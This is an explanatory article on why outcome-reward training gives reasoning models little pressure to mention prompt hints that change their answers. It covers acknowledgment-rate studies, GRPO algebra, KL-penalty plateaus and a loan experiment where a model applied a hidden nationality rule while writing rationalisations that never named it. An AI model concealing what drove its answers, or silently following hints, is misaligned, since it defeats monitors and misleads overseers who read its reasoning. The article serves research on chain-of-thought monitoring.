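# Why outcome rewards give little pressure toward disclosing answer-changing influences

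## Hints, acknowledgment and the curve to be explained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Developers and safety researchers read traces, or have a second model read them, to find out what led a model to an answer or an action. This helps only to the extent that the trace includes what influenced the model, a property researchers call faithfulness. One common way to test faithfulness is to put a cue in the prompt and check whether it appears in the trace.

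A model might answer C to a four-option chemistry question, but switch to B when a sentence before the question says that a Stanford chemistry professor believes the answer is B. Its second reasoning trace might work through the reaction and find a reason to prefer B without mentioning the professor. The added sentence is a hint, which is a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer, right or wrong. In this case it is also an answer-changing influence, which is anything in the prompt without which the model would have answered differently. Someone who read only the second trace would think the model chose B because of the chemistry.

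Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large test of this kind, with a professor hint much like the one above. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint. A hint counted as having changed the answer only if the two answers differed and the second matched the option that the hint named. Only the traces from those cases went on to a judge, which decided whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate is then a fraction:

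acknowledgment rate = (cases where the hint changed the answer and the trace says that the hint mattered) ÷ (all cases where the hint changed the answer)

Suppose that a model sees 100 hinted questions and switches to the hinted option on 30 of them, and that 12 of those 30 traces give the hint as a reason. The acknowledgment rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The other 70 questions are excluded, including any on which the trace discusses the hint at length and rejects it. The follow rate is the share of all hinted questions on which the model gives the hinted answer, including those it would have answered the same way without the hint. The two rates can move independently, and the number of switched answers, which is the denominator of the acknowledgment rate, can grow or shrink as the model changes.

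The denominator may also include a few switches that had little to do with the hint's content. Young set the sampling temperature to zero and fixed the random seed to make the runs repeatable, but almost any extra text can change the answer to a close question.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning is a standard part of training reasoning models. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker compares each final answer with the known solution, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define the reward as depending only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it. If the answer key for the chemistry question gives C, an attempt that ends in B earns nothing, whether or not its reasoning mentions the professor.

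### The curve as later works report it

In early 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported how a model's acknowledgment of planted cues changed during this kind of training. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of reward design by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), faithfulness, measured by whether the model mentions the cue, improved at first and then levelled off without saturating. Young describes the gains as "modest and plateauing". Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, cite the Anthropic study and a later one by Guan and colleagues for a pattern of early gains that often plateaued or regressed with longer training.

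These accounts give the same shape for the curve but almost no other detail, omitting its starting level, its final level and the number of training steps it covered. Two percentages often appear beside the finding, 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1. Young reports both as rates for finished models, so neither is the level at which the curve plateaued.

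The accounts also omit which tasks the developers trained the model on, and this gap matters more than the missing percentages. If the training problems contained no exploitable cues, the model never had a planted hint to disclose during training, and the early rise must have been a side effect of learning something else. If they did contain cues, the training may have taught the model to use them. Young and Pan et al. both mention another experiment from the same study, in which reinforcement learning did increase the model's use of hints that raised its reward. Young reports that the model disclosed this use in its trace less than 2% of the time. The two experiments gave quite different results on disclosure, so they should not be merged into one curve.

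### How far the finding reaches

The original curve comes from one model, and later training runs reproduce it only in part. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on several kinds of data for 800 steps. They measured monitorability, or how well a reader of the trace can tell what drove the model's behaviour, as the product of a monitor's sensitivity and specificity, so that 1 is perfect. Averaged over both models, training on mathematics raised monitorability by at most 0.11 within the first 300 steps, after which it fell by 0.04 from that peak. Training on science raised it by 0.06 and then had no further effect. Training on a mixture of all the data raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09, so growth slowed but did not level off. The early figures use the best value reached in the first phase, which somewhat overstates the early gain, because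 the highest of several noisy readings tends to be above the starting point even if nothing has changed. The rough shape still recurs across most of the evaluations, but there are exceptions. After training on science, for example, the larger model became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code.

Other runs show no lasting rise in acknowledgment. *CRoS* (2026) compares a base model with the same model after outcome-reward training and finds that average acknowledgment over four hint types fell from 20.2% to 18.8%. Acknowledgment of hints hidden in metadata rose from 11.1% to 16.0%, while acknowledgment of the other three types fell. The paper suggests that outcome rewards may push models toward shortcuts, but a drop of 1.4 points is weak evidence for that, and comparing two endpoints would miss a temporary rise between them. The comparison does show that a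 model can acknowledge hints no more often after outcome training than before. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the training problems themselves contained hints reliable enough to be worth following. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model follow wrong hints much more often, while the rate at which it mentioned them stayed low and unstable.

Measures that do not use hints also give mixed results. Yu and colleagues tested how much the final answer depends on the trace by cutting the trace short and checking whether the answer's probability changed. In 19 of 40 tasks, outcome-based training lowered this dependence. *RFEval* (2026) compares versions of the same model family that differ only in their later training, and reports that reinforcement learning can lower faithfulness as the paper measures it.

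The level of acknowledgment also varies widely between finished models. For *Lie to Me*, Young tested twelve open-weight reasoning models from nine families on 498 multiple-choice questions. Five kinds of textual hint, each pointing to a wrong answer, changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with those hints. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate pipeline then each judged the traces. The pipeline first searched for telltale phrases, then sent traces without a match to a panel of three language models.

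| Model | Acknowledgment rate, pipeline | Acknowledgment rate, Claude Sonnet 4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
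| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The Sonnet judge's scores for the models range from 39.7% to 89.9%. All twelve had gone through some form of reinforcement learning, so such training does not bring every model to the same ceiling. Neither model size (R² of 0.07 in a regression on active parameters) nor trace length explains much of the spread. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size. The claim about size is well supported, since QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters but score almost 25 points apart. There is weaker evidence for the effect of training method, because the twelve recipes differ in many ways at once and the comparison doesn't isolate any of them. The study also has no checkpoints from within training, so it cannot show whether any model's score rose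 and then plateaued.

### Why rates from different studies do not line up

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in *Lie to Me*. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference. His hints were more explicit. For example, he stated the hint about the grading system in plain English, while the earlier study used a snippet of Python code. The company serving the model may also have updated it between the studies, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

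Acknowledgment rates can differ by tens of percentage points depending only on the type of hint. Across the twelve models, the Sonnet judge found acknowledgment in 35.5% of cases where the hint cited the model's own earlier answer, 53.9% where it cited an expert, and 79.4% where it claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. The gap can be wider for a single model, as with Qwen3.5-27B, which acknowledged the expert hint 24.2% of the time and the grading-system hint 96.4% of the time. An average over hint types therefore depends on which types a study includes and how often each changes an answer.

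The effect of the judge is easier to isolate, because *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied several judges to the same 10,276 traces. The phrase search alone passed 74.4%, the full pipeline 82.6% and the Sonnet judge 69.7%. (The paper's phrase-search rates by hint type imply about 82% overall, so the 74.4% figure needs some caution. The other two figures match their breakdowns.) Most of the disagreement comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. A trace that says "the professor suggests B, but let me check" matches a phrase, which is enough to pass the pipeline, whereas the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. On expert-opinion hints, the pipeline passed 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet passed only 2 that the pipeline rejected.

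Even the ranking of the models depends on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two judges, which is hard to reconcile with the reversals its companion paper reports.

The acknowledgment rate also depends on whether it is measured in the reasoning trace or the final answer. A rough keyword count in *Lie to Me* found signs of acknowledgment in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may simply arise because final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short, with room for little besides the choice. Under either explanation, the rate in answers can't be inferred from the rate in traces.

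Researchers also dispute what a missing acknowledgment means. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace compresses a lot of computation into a line of prose, so it can omit the hint and still describe other steps accurately. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful according to other metrics. This is a good reason not to treat the acknowledgment rate as a general score for honesty. But the trace in the chemistry example still doesn't show a reader why the answer changed from C to B, because it leaves out the one fact that would explain the change.

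A study that keeps the same hints and the same judge throughout training can show that the curve rises and then levels off, even if the absolute numbers mean little. The height of the plateau is much less reliable, because a more lenient judge could raise it considerably.

### What needs explaining

The finding contains three facts, and an explanation of one may not explain the others. First, acknowledgment rose early in training, although nobody rewarded it. Part of that rise could come from the denominator, if training changed which hints still altered the answer. Second, acknowledgment stopped rising while training continued. Third, it settled well short of full disclosure, at a level that could have been higher or lower. For instance, a theory of why the reward gives no incentive to acknowledge hints would fit the plateau but would not explain the early rise.

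The simplest of the four main explanations is that the reward does not depend on what the trace says about the hint, so training does not directly favour disclosure. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a case consistent with this, in which a 7-billion-parameter chat model learned through reinforcement learning to decide loan applications by attributes such as nationality, but rarely gave them as factors in its reasoning.

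Another explanation is pressure toward brevity. An acknowledgment adds words without making the answer more correct, so anything that shortens traces may remove it.

A third explanation is that how often a model names its influences depends largely on habits it had before outcome-based training began, and that this training changes those habits only a little. The habits would come from its pretraining text and from the chat training that turned it into an assistant.

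The last is that some influences bypass the written reasoning. In *Of Chains and Gains*, a study of models that score image quality, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two routes from the input to the score, one through the written reasoning and a direct one that bypasses it. If a hint works by the direct route, it can change the answer from C to B without any step in the written reasoning depending on it.

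## What an outcome reward does to an acknowledging sentence

A reward that scores only the final answer still changes how a model words its traces, because the update acts on everything the model wrote before that answer. Whether the change favours acknowledging a hint depends mainly on the difference in average reward between traces that acknowledge it and traces that do not.

### One update, step by step

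Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO is a policy gradient method, so it raises the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a baseline. The baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question, whereas some older methods train a second model to estimate it.

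In the chemistry question, the professor's hint points to B, but the answer key gives C. The model writes eight traces, five ending in C and three in B. In one of the B traces, it writes that it chose B because of the professor's opinion. The checker gives each C trace a reward of 1 and each B trace 0, for an average of 0.625. Subtracting that average gives each C trace an advantage of +0.375 and each B trace −0.625. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.48 here, which rescales the advantages without changing their signs.

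The update applies a trace's advantage to every token in it (tokens are the words and word fragments a model writes one at a time). In the objective given in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), each trace has one reward and one advantage, which multiplies the term for each token. The sentence about the professor therefore gets −0.625, and so does any sound chemistry in the same trace. The two B traces that never mention the professor also get −0.625. Had the answer key given B, the average would have been 0.375 and all three B traces would have got +0.625. The update would then have made the same acknowledging sentence more likely.

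The credit an acknowledging sentence gets depends only on the answer it accompanies. GRPO does no credit assignment within a trace, meaning it doesn't work out which steps earned the reward. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that a model can keep getting rewarded while relying on wrong intermediate steps, because the checker doesn't identify which choices led to success. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an April 2025 blog post, argues that training reinforces any text in a trace that correlates with reward, whether or not the text helped to earn it.

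If all eight traces in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient, leaving only the KL penalty if the recipe has one. The reward on a hinted question can therefore change how often the model acknowledges hints only while the model sometimes gets that question right and sometimes wrong.

### The pressure on acknowledgment

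Let p be the share of sampled traces on a hinted question that acknowledge the hint. Let R1 be the average reward of those traces and R0 the average reward of all the others. The mean reward is pR1 + (1 − p)R0, and subtracting it gives the average advantage of each kind of trace:

acknowledging traces: (1 − p)(R1 − R0)

other traces: −p(R1 − R0)

It is easiest to follow the log-odds of p, which is log(p/(1 − p)), because it can take any value while p has to stay between 0 and 1. A policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the rate at which the log-probability of that kind of trace changes with the log-odds. This rate is 1 − p for acknowledging traces and −p for the others. Weighting the two products by how often each kind of trace occurs gives

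p × (1 − p) × (1 − p)(R1 − R0) + (1 − p) × p × p(R1 − R0) = p(1 − p)(R1 − R0)

This is the average push per trace on the log-odds of acknowledgment. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an expression of the same form for good and bad solutions. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) proves it for two competing verdicts and a group of n samples, where the total push is n − 1 times this expression. The factor is n − 1 rather than n because each sample's reward is included in the mean that GRPO subtracts from it.

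Suppose that acknowledging traces are right slightly more often, so that R1 − R0 = 0.02. If 20% of traces acknowledge the hint, the push is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.0032. If only 2% do, the push is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.00039, about eight times smaller. The push toward correct answers on a question the model gets right half the time is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, roughly 80 times the first figure and 640 times the second.

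The share responds even more weakly than the log-odds, because a small change in log-odds moves a share near zero very little. Converting a change in log-odds to a change in share multiplies it by p(1 − p) a second time, so a share of 2% initially rises about 67 times more slowly than a share of 20%. A low share also means that fewer sampled groups contain an acknowledging trace. In groups of eight, 83% contain at least one when p is 0.20, against 15% when p is 0.02. If the model never acknowledges the hint, there is nothing to reinforce. Rad and colleagues make the general point that this kind of training can't create a type of response whose starting probability is zero.

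A gap of 0.02 is also small compared with the noise. With rewards of 0 or 1 and about half the answers right, the gap's standard error falls to 0.02 only after around 3,900 traces at p = 0.20, and around 32,000 at p = 0.02. With fewer traces, chance differences in which ones were right can move acknowledgment in either direction. When R1 equals R0, the average push is zero, and any movement on that question comes from chance or from updates on other questions.

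### Adding a KL penalty

The push can be weak and still move acknowledgment a long way, given enough steps, unless something opposes it. One candidate is the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting version. If p₀ is the starting share and b is the weight of the penalty, training maximises

pR1 + (1 − p)R0 − b[p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The bracket is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the current shares are from the starting ones. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

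p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp((R1 − R0)/b)

With a gap of 0.02 and b = 0.04, the multiplier is exp(0.5), or about 1.65. A starting share of 20% (odds of 0.25) rises to about 29% (odds of 0.41) and stays there, because any further increase would add more penalty than reward. A starting share of 2% would settle at about 3.3%. Rad and colleagues analyse a similar model with a slightly different formula and also find a single stable level strictly between 0 and 1 for any positive penalty weight.

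This example illustrates how a plateau could arise, but it is not fitted to any measured curve, and the 29% depends heavily on the inputs. With b = 0.001, the same gap would raise the share to almost 100%. With b still at 0.04, standard GRPO would divide rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 on a question where the model earns the reward half the time. That would double the effective gap and put the plateau at about 40%.

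The formula also assumes that all acknowledging traces have the same expected reward, and that all other traces have the same expected reward as each other. In practice a trace largely determines its answer. Suppose instead that each trace is either right or wrong, and that 62% of acknowledging traces and 60% of the others are right at the start. The gap is again 0.02. With b = 0.04, the reward for a right answer is much larger than the penalty, so the model drops nearly all its wrong traces and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. Of the right traces, 0.124 out of 0.604, or 20.5%, acknowledge the hint. Under this assumption acknowledgment rises by half a percentage point instead of nine, then stops rising because both kinds of trace are nearly always right.

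According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the original GRPO applies the penalty token by token, without accounting for how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. Its gradient therefore does not fully match the intended objective, so a real run may not end up where the formula predicts.

Many current recipes have no KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leave it out to encourage exploration. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) leaves it out because the model being trained and its reference copy did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers of the large open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

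Other training runs still need the divergence penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty got worse over training on tasks with sparse rewards. The paper's controlled experiments use a penalty weight of 0.04, but the penalty measures divergence from the most recent sampling snapshot, which steadies training without keeping the model close to its initial behavior. The paper's runs on grade-school mathematics use a weight of 0.001.

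Without a penalty for diverging from the starting model, a constant positive gap would push the acknowledgment rate toward 100%, however slowly, so a plateau would need another cause. For example, if the developers of OLMo-3-7B-Think trained it without a KL penalty, such a penalty cannot explain why its acknowledgment rate in Young's test stayed well below 100%.

### Training with no hints, good hints and bad hints

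The sign of R1 − R0 depends on what the training questions contain. If they contain no hints, the reward puts no direct pressure on acknowledgment, but it can still affect it indirectly because the model uses the same weights for all questions. Bottman and Oblomkov write the first-order effect of a training step on any prompt, including one outside the training batch, as a sum over the training prompts. Each term is the push from one training prompt multiplied by the inner product of that prompt's gradient and the affected prompt's gradient. This inner product measures how much an update on one prompt changes behaviour on the other. For example, training on ordinary mathematics might reward traces that reread the wording of the question. The model could then mention a professor's opinion more often when a later test includes one.

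If the training questions do contain hints, a little more algebra gives the gap. Say that a hint is right with probability q, and that the model is right with probability a when it works the problem out for itself. Traces that acknowledge the hint as their reason follow it, so they earn q on average. Of the remaining traces, a share f follow the hint silently and the rest ignore it. Then R0 = fq + (1 − f)a, and the gap is

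R1 − R0 = (1 − f)(q − a)

The table gives three examples in which the model's own accuracy is 60%.

| Training hints | Hint is right | Other traces that follow it silently | R1 | R0 | R1 − R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct, early in training | 90% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Mostly correct, later in training | 90% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.885 | +0.015 |
| Misleading | 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

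When hints are mostly correct, an outcome reward favours acknowledgment at first, because a trace that cites the hint always follows it, so it is usually correct. The advantage shrinks as the model learns to follow hints without mentioning them, and reaches zero once every trace follows them. This fits the low mention rate in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, where the training problems contained reliable hints. The reward discourages acknowledgment if the hints are misleading, because traces that cite them are usually wrong.

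*Vestigial reasoning in RL* gives an example from loan decisions, where a model tends, before training, to approve applicants whose income exceeds their expenses. If the reward follows that rule, traces that reason openly from net income tend to reach the right answer. Under the opposite rule, such reasoning leads to wrong answers, so training favours traces that leave out net income or play it down.

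The share p in these calculations differs from the acknowledgment rate, which excludes traces that ignore the hint. All the traces counted in that rate give the hinted answer, so they earn the same reward whether or not they acknowledge the hint. Outcome rewards therefore do not directly favour acknowledgment among these traces, even when they strongly favour or discourage following the hint.

Equal rewards still don't guarantee a constant acknowledgment rate. Rad and colleagues model training with a separate adjustable score for each type of response. In that model, when several types are equally good, the one that is most common at the start eventually replaces the rest, because it appears in more samples and so gets more reinforcement. Suppose that 40% of traces follow a correct hint silently and 10% follow it with an acknowledgment. The score for silent following would rise four times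 as fast, and the acknowledgment rate among traces that follow the hint would fall from its initial 20%. With misleading hints, silent following would decline faster, so the acknowledgment rate could rise even while acknowledging traces became rarer. Language models have no separate score for each type of trace, and a KL penalty would pull the proportions back toward their starting values, so the size of this effect in practice is uncertain.

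### The loan-approval experiment

*Do models say what they learn?* describes the most direct test of what happens when the reward depends on an attribute that the trace doesn't need to name. It trained the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on invented loan applications that listed each applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main run, the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model was prompted to act as a loan officer, write out its reasoning and then give a recommendation.

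Training used GRPO with eight samples per application and a KL weight of 0.04. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, and proper formatting and a valid answer earned smaller rewards. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps, and its recommendations followed nationality on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

The share of responses containing the word "Canadian" or "American" barely changed, from 42.8% before training to 43.9% after it, and most of these mentions came in a routine summary of the application. The trained model reportedly never gave nationality as a factor in its decision. Instead, it described the other facts differently depending on the applicant's nationality. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model's reasoning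 described this as a minor concern for the Canadian, but as financial strain with a relatively high risk of default for the American.

The next experiment tested whether the trace affected the recommendation. It took 1,200 cases in which the trace did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the old trace and had the model produce a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, even though the rule now called for the opposite decision. The old trace therefore outweighed the nationality in the prompt in most cases, which shows that it carried information about nationality without naming it.

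In the discussion below the post, a reader questioned how strong the evidence from the swap test is. The reader suggested that the model decides based on the nationality, writes a rationalisation to match, and then reads the decision back from the rationalisation because that is easier than finding one word in the prompt. With more training, on this account, the model might learn to ignore the rationalisation. Follow-up tests showed that the trace did not fully determine the recommendation. When the model could add more reasoning after the old trace, 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When it kept only the first half of the trace and rewrote the rest, 37% did.

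Another follow-up, reported in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, removed the trace and made the trained model answer immediately. Its recommendations then followed nationality 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would score 50%, so the post's conclusion that the model can do most of the task without a trace is too strong. If the model knew the answer in some cases and guessed in the others, it knew the answer in about 47% and 63% of cases, respectively. The prompt could affect the recommendation directly, but the trace still made a large difference.

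### When training changed what the model said

The authors repeated the experiment with other rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation or net income. The model learned all of them, except that it only partly learned a rule to approve applicants with only a high school degree. A second language model judged whether each response used the relevant attribute to justify its recommendation, which the authors call articulation. Articulation rose for some attributes and fell for others, mostly by modest amounts, and it usually stayed well below what the model's decisions warranted. The main exception was the rule to approve applicants with positive net income, which the model often cited. The model could also mention an attribute without using it to justify the recommendation. Mentions of gender rose from about 75% to 98% of responses, yet the model seldom gave gender as a reason.

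The direction of the change depended on the model's behaviour before training. Articulation tended to rise during training for rules where using the attribute in the reasoning had correlated positively with giving the correct answer, and to fall for rules where the correlation had been negative.

The formula predicts this pattern. If a correct answer counts as 1, the covariance between "the trace uses the attribute" and "the answer is correct" is exactly p(1 − p)(R1 − R0). The correlation is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it always has the same sign as the initial push. The formula may also explain why the changes were modest. In the nationality run, traces that did not give nationality as a reason reached the right recommendation about 99.5% of the time. Naming it could have added at most half a percentage point to accuracy, so there was almost no gap in reward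 for training to act on.

The researchers call the work preliminary and below publication standard, and they are more cautious about the comparison between attributes than about the nationality result. They tested only one model, and earlier chat training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender openly. If so, its silence about those attributes reflects that training as much as the reward. The decisions also needed no multi-step reasoning, and more complex behaviour may be harder for a model to learn without writing out its reasoning.

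Articulation was also hard to define. A model trained to approve applicants with negative net income often discussed net income, but called a surplus "small" when rejecting an applicant and a deficit negligible when approving one. The judge counted such responses as using the attribute, although they concealed the actual rule. The authors think their figures probably overstate how faithful the traces were.

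### Whether saying it should help

One objection is that writing out the deciding factor should make a model use it more reliably, so traces that do so would earn more reward and become more common. The loan experiment paper raises this objection, reports that it was expected to have some force, and cites two cases in its favour. Models trained on mathematics learn to backtrack openly when they notice a mistake, and models that learned elaborate ways to cheat on coding tasks usually described the trick in their traces.

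Theory supports the objection for tasks that need several steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a model that must follow a chain of links from start to end and whose reward depends only on the last token. This training leads to step-by-step reasoning, but only with the right data. In this task, each written step gives the model something to build on, so writing the steps makes R1 much larger than R0.

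When a hint names the answer, the model only has to copy a letter from the prompt, just as the loan model only had to check for one word. It can do this without mentioning the hint, so acknowledging the hint adds little or nothing to its accuracy. If training also penalizes length, the extra words slightly reduce R1.

The swap test also counts against the objection. The loan model did rely on its trace, which improved its accuracy by roughly 18 to 26 percentage points over answering immediately. But the useful part of the trace was a suitably negative or positive description of the applicant's finances, which worked as well as a statement about nationality would have. Even when writing helps a model use an influence, the reward favours any text that carries the information forward, and a reader may not recognise that text as a disclosure.

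The objection is therefore strongest for influences that take work to use. If a hint is a coded message or a long program, the model might need to decode it in its written reasoning, which would reveal the hint. The loan paper leaves open how complex a learned behaviour can become while a model still keeps it out of its traces.

### A theory of which behaviour wins

*Honesty Is a Race* offers a more complete theory of the behaviour that outcome rewards select, though it concerns verdicts and not the acknowledgment of hints. Bottman and Oblomkov consider a model that has to say whether a program contains a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. If it answers "correct", no test can prove it right. The model receives a reward of b for answering "correct" and r for a confirmed bug. When the program does have a bug, "correct"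 is a bluff that is always rewarded, while an honest attempt is rewarded only if the program fails on the input supplied.

Bottman and Oblomkov's rule is that a training step makes the model more honest when (success rate × r)/b exceeds 1 + κ. The success rate is how often the model's honest attempts pass the check, and κ is the push from other programs, for which "correct" is the right answer. They tested the simpler version without κ in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and grade-school mathematics. Every run that started with a ratio of 0.8 or below collapsed, meaning it ended with almost no honest answers. No run that started above 1 collapsed. Some runs that started just below 1 recovered because training raised the success rate in time.

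An outcome reward neither checks for acknowledgment nor rewards it. A trace that follows a hint gets the same reward whether or not it acknowledges the hint, so the ratio is exactly 1. At that ratio, the threshold can't be used to predict from the hinted questions alone whether acknowledgment will rise or fall, and the direction depends on the rest of training. The rule also can't be used to predict the level of the plateau, but two of the experiments behind it provide evidence about acknowledgment.

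One study compares the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, whether or not their evidence was valid. In the two logic-puzzle comparisons where the model kept making honest attempts, the rate of valid evidence stayed at its starting level of 77% under the lottery but rose to 86% and 87% under the checker. An outcome reward does not depend on acknowledgment, just as the lottery did not depend on validity, so this result is fairly direct evidence that a property can stay where it started during training if the reward does not depend on it.

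The other experiment shows how strongly training on other questions can affect a model's answers. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter coding model identified 66% of buggy programs as buggy. Ten steps of training on a mixture of buggy and correct programs reduced this to 26%, even though the ratio of 1.25 should eventually favour honesty. With the same payoffs but training on only buggy programs, the figure rose to 92%. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is far larger than the effect of a 0.02 gap in reward. If acknowledgment can be influenced similarly, the choice of training questions could affect it more than anything that happens on the hinted questions.

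That remains a conjecture. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. Their verdict was a single choice, which the coding and logic models made at the start of the answer. An acknowledgment can appear anywhere in a trace and be worded in many ways. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how far an update on an ordinary training question changes the probability of a verdict, but not of an acknowledging sentence. Researchers would need that second measurement to apply the theory to hints.

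## Why acknowledgment can rise early and then stop rising

An unrewarded behaviour can become more common if it tends to occur alongside a rewarded one, because updates act on whole traces. For instance, if rereading the question helps a model earn reward, and traces with rereading often mention the professor's opinion, training could make both more common.

### How a side effect rises and levels off

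Suppose that, among traces in which a hint changed the answer, the model rereads the prompt in 20%. It acknowledges the hint in half of the traces where it rereads and in 10% of the others, so the acknowledgment rate is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 18%. If rereading helps the model answer training questions correctly, training makes rereading more common. Once the model rereads in 90% of traces, the acknowledgment rate is 46%. The rate reaches 50% when the model rereads in every trace, and it can't rise further unless something else changes.

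This small example reproduces the early rise, the levelling off and the shortfall from full disclosure without any reward for acknowledgment itself. Under the formula for the push on acknowledgment, if two habits start equally common, one that raises accuracy by 10 percentage points gets five times the push of one that raises it by 2 points.

Other habits could have the same effect. A model that checks multiple-choice options one by one will reach the option named in the hint, and may then say why that option deserves a second look. A longer reasoning trace also has more sentences where the hint could come up. Yu and colleagues found that traces that grew longer during training also tended to become more important to the answer and easier for another model to follow. These two properties rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the trace ended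 up contributing little, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Training therefore seems to shape traces mainly where they contribute to the answer. On other tasks, there may be no rewarded habit that leads the model to mention the hint as a side effect.

The rise should end when the habit is established. Bottman and Oblomkov observed a side effect that faded similarly, although it was harmful and affected verdicts rather than acknowledgment. Their model had to say whether a goal could be derived from given facts and rules. Training on derivable goals pushed it toward answering "derivable" for every goal, including underivable ones. Each goal stopped adding to this push once the model gave the same verdict on it in every sample. In runs where the reward only slightly favoured honesty, honest verdicts on underivable goals first became rarer, then recovered after the verdicts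 on derivable goals stopped varying. A side effect of training on other questions can therefore be strong early and nearly vanish later, with no change to the reward.

### Early gains from training without hints

The most detailed evidence on the timing comes from Xiong and colleagues, whose curves for several kinds of training data mostly rose early and then slowed. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, which had already learned from examples to write long traces. They trained separate copies on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems, 3,600 science problems or 5,000 instruction-following tasks. In the instruction-following tasks, a program checks whether the output obeys constraints in the prompt. They trained other copies on all four sets, or on all except instruction following.

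Training used GRPO, with 16 attempts per question and up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. The reward was the task score plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The misleading hints appeared only in the evaluation, so acknowledging one could not have earned reward. In most tests, the hint was a professor's opinion, a snippet of grading code or a claim of unauthorised access to the answer. A monitor, the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then judged whether the hint had influenced each answer.

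The exact score for each question is

monitorability = corrected sensitivity × √(specificity with the hint × specificity without it)

The two specificities are the shares of traces that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. One covers cases where the model sees the hint but doesn't give the hinted answer, and the other covers prompts with no hint. The correction to the sensitivity allows for answers that match the hint by coincidence. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 15% without it. The hint then accounts for 45 of every 60 hinted answers, or 75%. If the monitor flags 45% of all the hinted answers given with the hint, the corrected sensitivity is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. With specificities of 0.90 and 0.95, the score is about 0.55.

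Unlike the acknowledgment rate, this score drops with false alarms and, under the monitor's instructions, also counts traces where the model mentions the hint and then tries to check or justify it. A habit of rereading the prompt could therefore raise the score even if the model gave the hint as its reason no more often than before.

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
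|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four sets | +0.15 | +0.09 |
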